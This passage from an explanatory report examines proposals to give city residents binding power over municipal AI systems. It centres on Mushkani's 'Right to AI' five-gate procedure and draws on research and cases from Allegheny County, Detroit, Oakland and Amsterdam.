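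Before closing a case, the city would generate new images from a standard set of prompts to check that the problem was gone. It could close the case only if the affected group was satisfied and a rotating jury of citizens approved. The jury would also settle disputed cases, which would surely include the police images. One group could report the officers as a harm, and after the city removed them from the images, another could report that the streets no longer looked safe. Both reports might pass the threshold, and the formula would not help the jury choose between them.

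## Proposals to give residents binding power over city AI

Residents helped shape the systems in Amsterdam, Pittsburgh and Montreal, but officials, charity staff and researchers kept the final decisions. Critics say participation in AI usually works this way. Some want residents to have formal powers, including a say in whether a city uses a system at all. Mushkani has proposed a "Right to AI" for cities, one such proposal worked out in detail.

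### How much participants usually decide

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues searched computing conference proceedings for projects that had used participatory methods to design an AI system. They found 80 papers and coded each by why people took part, what they could influence, who they were and how they contributed. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

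| What participants did | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Gave preferences or values, for example in interviews | 68 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Helped shape the system's purpose and scope | 8 |
| Influenced the model, such as its features or decision threshold | 8 |
| Took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Could rule out using AI | 0 |

In 74 of the projects, the project leaders chose who took part.

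The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The search was for papers about designing AI, so it would probably have missed any project whose participants rejected AI. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that these were "AI projects" from the start. The papers also aren't a sample of city systems. But the search didn't exclude projects that let people influence the model, and only one project in ten did so.

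The interviewees blamed deadlines, short-term funding and targets set by management. One said "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time and argued that this was better than nothing.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, think participation can be worse than nothing. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people mainly to make its plans look legitimate. They also point out that millions of people already participate in AI by labelling images or solving the puzzles that websites use to block bots, often without pay and sometimes without knowing it. They want organisations to treat this as work by asking for people's consent and paying them. They also want short consultations to fit the place and the people concerned, and any project that claims to pursue justice to be a long-term partnership.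 Such partnerships have to start again in each new place, so they are hard to reconcile with the business model of most software companies, which profit by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost.

In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues support participation but cite British colonial rule in Africa as a precedent for its misuse. Officials governed through local chiefs and used the chiefs' authority to make colonial rule look legitimate. Companies can also profit from work that volunteers do for their own community. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined a project to improve machine translation for African languages, and Birhane and colleagues worry that companies could use the resulting data without giving those communities anything back.

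In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to share the recordings with companies, so that Māori people would decide what anyone built from them. They could refuse because they held the data. City residents rarely have this leverage because the city already has the records about them, so they would need a legal power to refuse.

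In their workshop proposal, *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) support participatory design but write that there is limited evidence that it leads to responsible AI.

### Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that so little changes because officials have to document participation on forms that have room for attendance figures and comments on features but rarely for the objection that a system shouldn't exist. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, and they looked for it in 22 documents about three American systems.

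Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a model since 2016 to score families when somebody reports suspected child maltreatment. The county said community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. According to a 2018 evaluation, the outside stakeholders were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents records participation by a family whose data was in the system. The ethical review covered whether the model was accurate, but not whether it should treat signs of poverty as signs of danger.

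Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. At a council hearing in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that a mostly black city was using the technology on its residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council renewed the contract. One member, James Tate, said crime victims wanted every tool available. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a criticism of racial surveillance as just one preference among others. That may be right, but the council may also have understood the objection and still disagreed with it.

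A 2021 Detroit ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. It makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define and the council approves in closed session. Petty, who had campaigned for years, called this a slippery slope and described herself as "beyond exhausted".

Oakland went further by creating a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port. The council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected. Twenty-five jurisdictions had passed laws of this kind by 2021, and Saxena and colleagues write that such laws have slowed police purchases of technology.

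The commission's nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of withholding documents the commission had requested. Oakland shows that a city can require officials to hear from residents before it buys a system, but a commission can't give useful advice about that system without the relevant documents.

Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases because they differed, so the cases can't show how common each outcome is. The absence of an objection from official documents also doesn't prove that nobody raised one.

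### Five gates

Mushkani defines the Right to AI as a set of minimum procedures for city systems that score, map or picture public space. The thesis describes it as a right to share power over these systems, including the authority to contest, revise and decommission them, rather than a right to use AI services. The procedures draw on the two Montreal projects, a literature review and four workshops held there in 2024.

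They divide a system's life into five phases. Each phase ends at a gate, where somebody must decide whether the project may continue.

| Phase | Decision at the gate | What the city must have ready | Grounds for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-framing | May design begin? | A charter, a list of risks and a first value register | One score hides disputed values, or the charter doesn't rule out forbidden uses |
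| Co-design | May the city buy or build it? | Plans for data, testing, public explanation, oversight and complaints | No plan to report results by group, or no way to complain |
| Co-implementation | May a pilot begin? | Documentation of the model and data, and an analysis of errors | Unacceptable errors for some people or areas, or a system nobody can audit |
| Co-deployment | May use continue or expand? | Public notice, logs of use and an assessment of the pilot | Use beyond the approved purpose, or clusters of complaints |
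| Co-maintenance | Renew, revise or retire it? | A report on changes in the data and an updated register | Performance has drifted, or people still can't agree on or judge a criterion |

The value register is a public record of the criteria a system uses. It marks each criterion as agreed, contested or impossible to judge from the available data. In an invented example, residents agree on what makes a pavement step-free, so the city may combine their ratings into one score and use it in budgeting. They disagree about whether a crowded square is welcoming, so the city must report each group's ratings separately and log the reasons for the disagreement. Harassment doesn't show up in photographs, so the city may not use the model to judge it.

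Standing groups of residents, which Mushkani calls deliberative cells, would review the contested criteria and update the register. The thesis suggests 12 to 18 members who meet every three months. The city would choose most of them by stratified sampling (drawing people at random from within different groups) and reserve a few seats for organisations. City staff could advise but not vote, and an independent person would run the meetings. Members would get pay, childcare and translation.

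A simple lottery would not be enough for a group this small. If 2 percent of a city's residents used wheelchairs, 15 people chosen at random would include no wheelchair user about 74 percent of the time (0.98<sup>15</sup>). Stratified sampling can guarantee a wheelchair user a seat, but one member can't speak for everyone who uses a wheelchair.

### Contracts and forbidden uses

Cities buy much of their software, and a city that has signed the wrong contract may have no right to inspect a system or to stop using it without penalty. Mushkani therefore wants contracts to include the following:

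- the permitted and forbidden uses
- access for the city and independent auditors to documentation, test results and logs
- limits on reusing residents' data, and pay for those who take part
- rules for reporting results by group and recording disagreement
- a schedule and price for updates, with conditions for pausing the system, returning to an earlier version or retiring it

Saxena and colleagues report that Amsterdam's procurement strategy similarly asks vendors to show how they will involve citizens throughout a project. In 2025 the city was still working out how to evaluate whether vendors did so.

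The thesis also lists four prohibitions. A city must not use a high-impact system without a charter, buy a system it can't inspect, use scores meant for planning as grounds for punishment without separate authorisation and legal safeguards, or use a system for a new purpose without new approval. Only the ban on buying systems it can't inspect is absolute. The other three forbid an action only until someone approves it, so their effect depends on who gives the approval.

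The rules prohibit using street scores to make decisions about individuals, such as who qualifies for a service. Generated images can't count as evidence of public support or replace residents' involvement.

### One street redesign

Mushkani illustrates the procedure with a hypothetical street where a planning department wants to use a scoring model to decide which sections get accessibility improvements first. The department also wants to show residents computer-generated pictures of possible designs.

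The project team writes a charter that states which decisions the scores will inform and for how long. A deliberative cell looks for criteria that residents dispute or that photographs show poorly, and requires separate results for them. It also records in the register that nobody may use the scores for enforcement.

Residents then help define the criteria. The team decides whether people will rate the street alone, after discussion, or both, and writes down how it will explain the model's limits to the public. Before the pilot, the team publishes test results and identifies parts of the street with few usable photographs. The contract requires the vendor to report updates, and any major change to the model requires new approval.

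During the pilot, planners look for sections with consistently low accessibility ratings and for places where different groups' predicted ratings diverge. They weigh these results alongside engineering needs and the budget. At consultations, they label the pictures as synthetic, show the prompts and report how often residents had no preference. If residents often had no preference, the team arranges site visits or a discussion without pictures.

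Later, complaints come in from an area that the photographs cover poorly. The cell can recommend a pause, and the city then either goes back to an earlier version of the model or suspends the model until it has been tested and approved again.

This would catch several of the problems in the Montreal projects, such as maps that were less reliable in outer neighbourhoods. But the example begins after a department has already picked a scoring model. The charter form does let the city decline to authorise a system, so it allows for the objection that no system should be used at all. Nobody in the example, though, asks whether an inspector with a tape measure could find the missing ramps instead.

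The example also depends on complaints, which people in some places file more often than people in others. Suppose the model misjudges the streets of 20 people in each of two districts, and ten complaints from one district trigger a review. If 60 percent of those affected complain in District A and 20 percent in District B, the city gets 12 complaints from A and 4 from B, and reviews only A. Mushkani's other triggers, such as audits and checks on the data, would have to catch the errors in B. Most of the triggers have no numerical threshold, so each city would also have to decide how many complaints make a cluster.

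### Who can order a pause

In the 2026 paper, the deliberative cell can recommend a pause or a return to an earlier version, but can't order either. A project team runs the system, and the department's AI and ethics staff check that it follows the rules. A committee of the elected council authorises high-impact uses and any change of purpose. Residents can complain and appeal to an independent office.

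A right to advise while officials decide is placation, the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder, where Amsterdam's Participation Council also stood. A cell would be better placed than that council in practice, because it would have a right to see documents and officials would have to come back to it at every gate. Its control of the register might amount to partnership on that one matter if officials couldn't overrule its decision that a criterion was contested. Neither the paper nor the thesis settles whether they could.

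In places, the thesis goes further and proposes that a cell should be able to block a project at the first gate if, for example, the plan reduces contested values to a single score without justification. That would be a veto, which Arnstein counted as delegated power, the seventh rung of her ladder. The thesis's outline of a full version of the scheme also gives cells "pause authority", but its detailed description of their role lets them only recommend a pause. A city that adopted the proposal would need to choose between these versions, because only a binding power fits the right the thesis defines, which includes the authority to decommission a system.

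### What the law already requires

Most existing rules make officials disclose or assess a system without giving residents any part in the decision.

| Rule | What officials must do | Must they consult affected people first? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Local Law 35 | Report their tools every year | No |
| Amsterdam's Algorithm Register | Publish descriptions of algorithms | Not for the register itself |
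| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | No, though the preamble suggests it |
| EU data protection law, Article 35 | Assess high-risk uses of personal data | Only "where appropriate" |
| Detroit's 2021 ordinance | Hold a hearing and a council vote on new surveillance technology | Yes, except in emergencies |
| Oakland's surveillance ordinance | Get council approval after the commission's advice | Yes, through the commission |
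| Right to AI (proposed) | Pass five gates | Yes |

Residents can learn from New York's list that a tool exists, but usually only after an agency has started using it. Amsterdam's register gives more detail about how each system works, but it doesn't give residents a vote either. Both are still useful to a body like Oakland's commission, which has to know a system exists before it can ask for documents about it.

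Under the EU's AI Act, public bodies must assess most kinds of high-risk system before using them, including software that helps decide who gets welfare. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the possible harms, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The Act's preamble says public bodies could involve representatives of those groups where appropriate, but Article 27 doesn't require it. A city could therefore complete an assessment of a system like Smart Check without consulting any claimants.

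These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including welfare, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Software that scores streets probably wouldn't count as high-risk in either category, because the Act's list mostly concerns decisions about people. Mushkani's procedure would cover some of the harms to places that the Act leaves out.

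### Costs and objections

If New York sent all 86 of its listed tools through five gates, it would need 430 decisions, which would take a single cell more than 21 years if it met four times a year and made five decisions at each meeting. Mushkani's proposal covers only public-space systems and reduces this workload by sorting them into four tiers. Systems used for internal analysis would need only documentation and periodic review, while those that influence how the city distributes resources would go through every gate. Systems close to law enforcement would need special authorisation, and a city might ban them.

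However, a department in a hurry has a reason to assign its system a low tier. New York's child welfare ranking, for example, officially counts as only "informative".

In response to the complaint about cost, Mushkani points out that cities already pay for consultation on roads and buildings, and that harmful systems are expensive too. Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check before cancelling it. But review by residents also delays good systems. If residents spent a year reviewing a fairer order for tree inspections, people in Queens would keep waiting longer than people in Manhattan during that time.

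Paying members deals with the unpaid labour that Sloane and colleagues criticise and makes it easier for people with little money to serve. It does less to prevent exhaustion like Petty's, which came from years of campaigning without the result she wanted. Shorter terms would spread the work, but members would leave just as they had learned enough to question a vendor. The thesis proposes term limits and rotation without saying how long a term should last.

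Another objection is that residents lack the expertise. Mushkani replies that residents should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and leave the technical settings to experts. The line between the two isn't always clear. In Amsterdam, the choice between equal false positive shares and equal false positive rates determined how often the city would suspect an honest foreigner, even though it looked technical. Residents could make that choice if somebody showed them a table of the consequences, but experts might make it first because they treat it as a technical setting.

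Organised groups might also capture a cell, or the city might fill it with people who rarely object. Mushkani recommends public selection rules, rotation, independent facilitators and conflict-of-interest rules. These precautions are sensible, but Mushkani has no evidence yet on how well they work. Oakland offers a little evidence that an official advisory body can be independent, since Pandey and Saxena attribute the 2021 lawsuit against the city to the commission's chair.

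Mushkani would forbid cities to buy from vendors that refuse to open their systems, but concedes that companies' intellectual property claims could weaken the rules in practice. A large city can probably find another bidder, but a small town that needs software to schedule road repairs may have to accept the vendor's terms or do without, unless several towns negotiate together.

The hardest conflict is with elected councils. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation can't replace democratic politics, especially when a system involves the coercive enforcement of law. Voters can remove council members, but people outside a cell can't vote out its 15 members. Mushkani leaves the final decision with the council, which respects this objection but gives up most of the binding power that critics of consultation want. A council could delegate a limited veto instead. For example, a vote by the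 cell could suspend a system for 90 days, and the suspension would become permanent unless the council voted in public to restart the system and gave its reasons. Residents could then stop a system without persuading the officials who run it, and voters would still know that the council was responsible for the final decision.

No evidence yet shows whether any version of Mushkani's scheme would work. According to the thesis, nobody has evaluated it through a full municipal cycle of purchase, use, complaints, updates and retirement. Mushkani also warns that a city could complete every form and hold every workshop without changing anything. Mushkani proposes judging the procedure by whether it changes contracts, limits on use, spending or the operation of a system when residents disagree or an audit finds harm.
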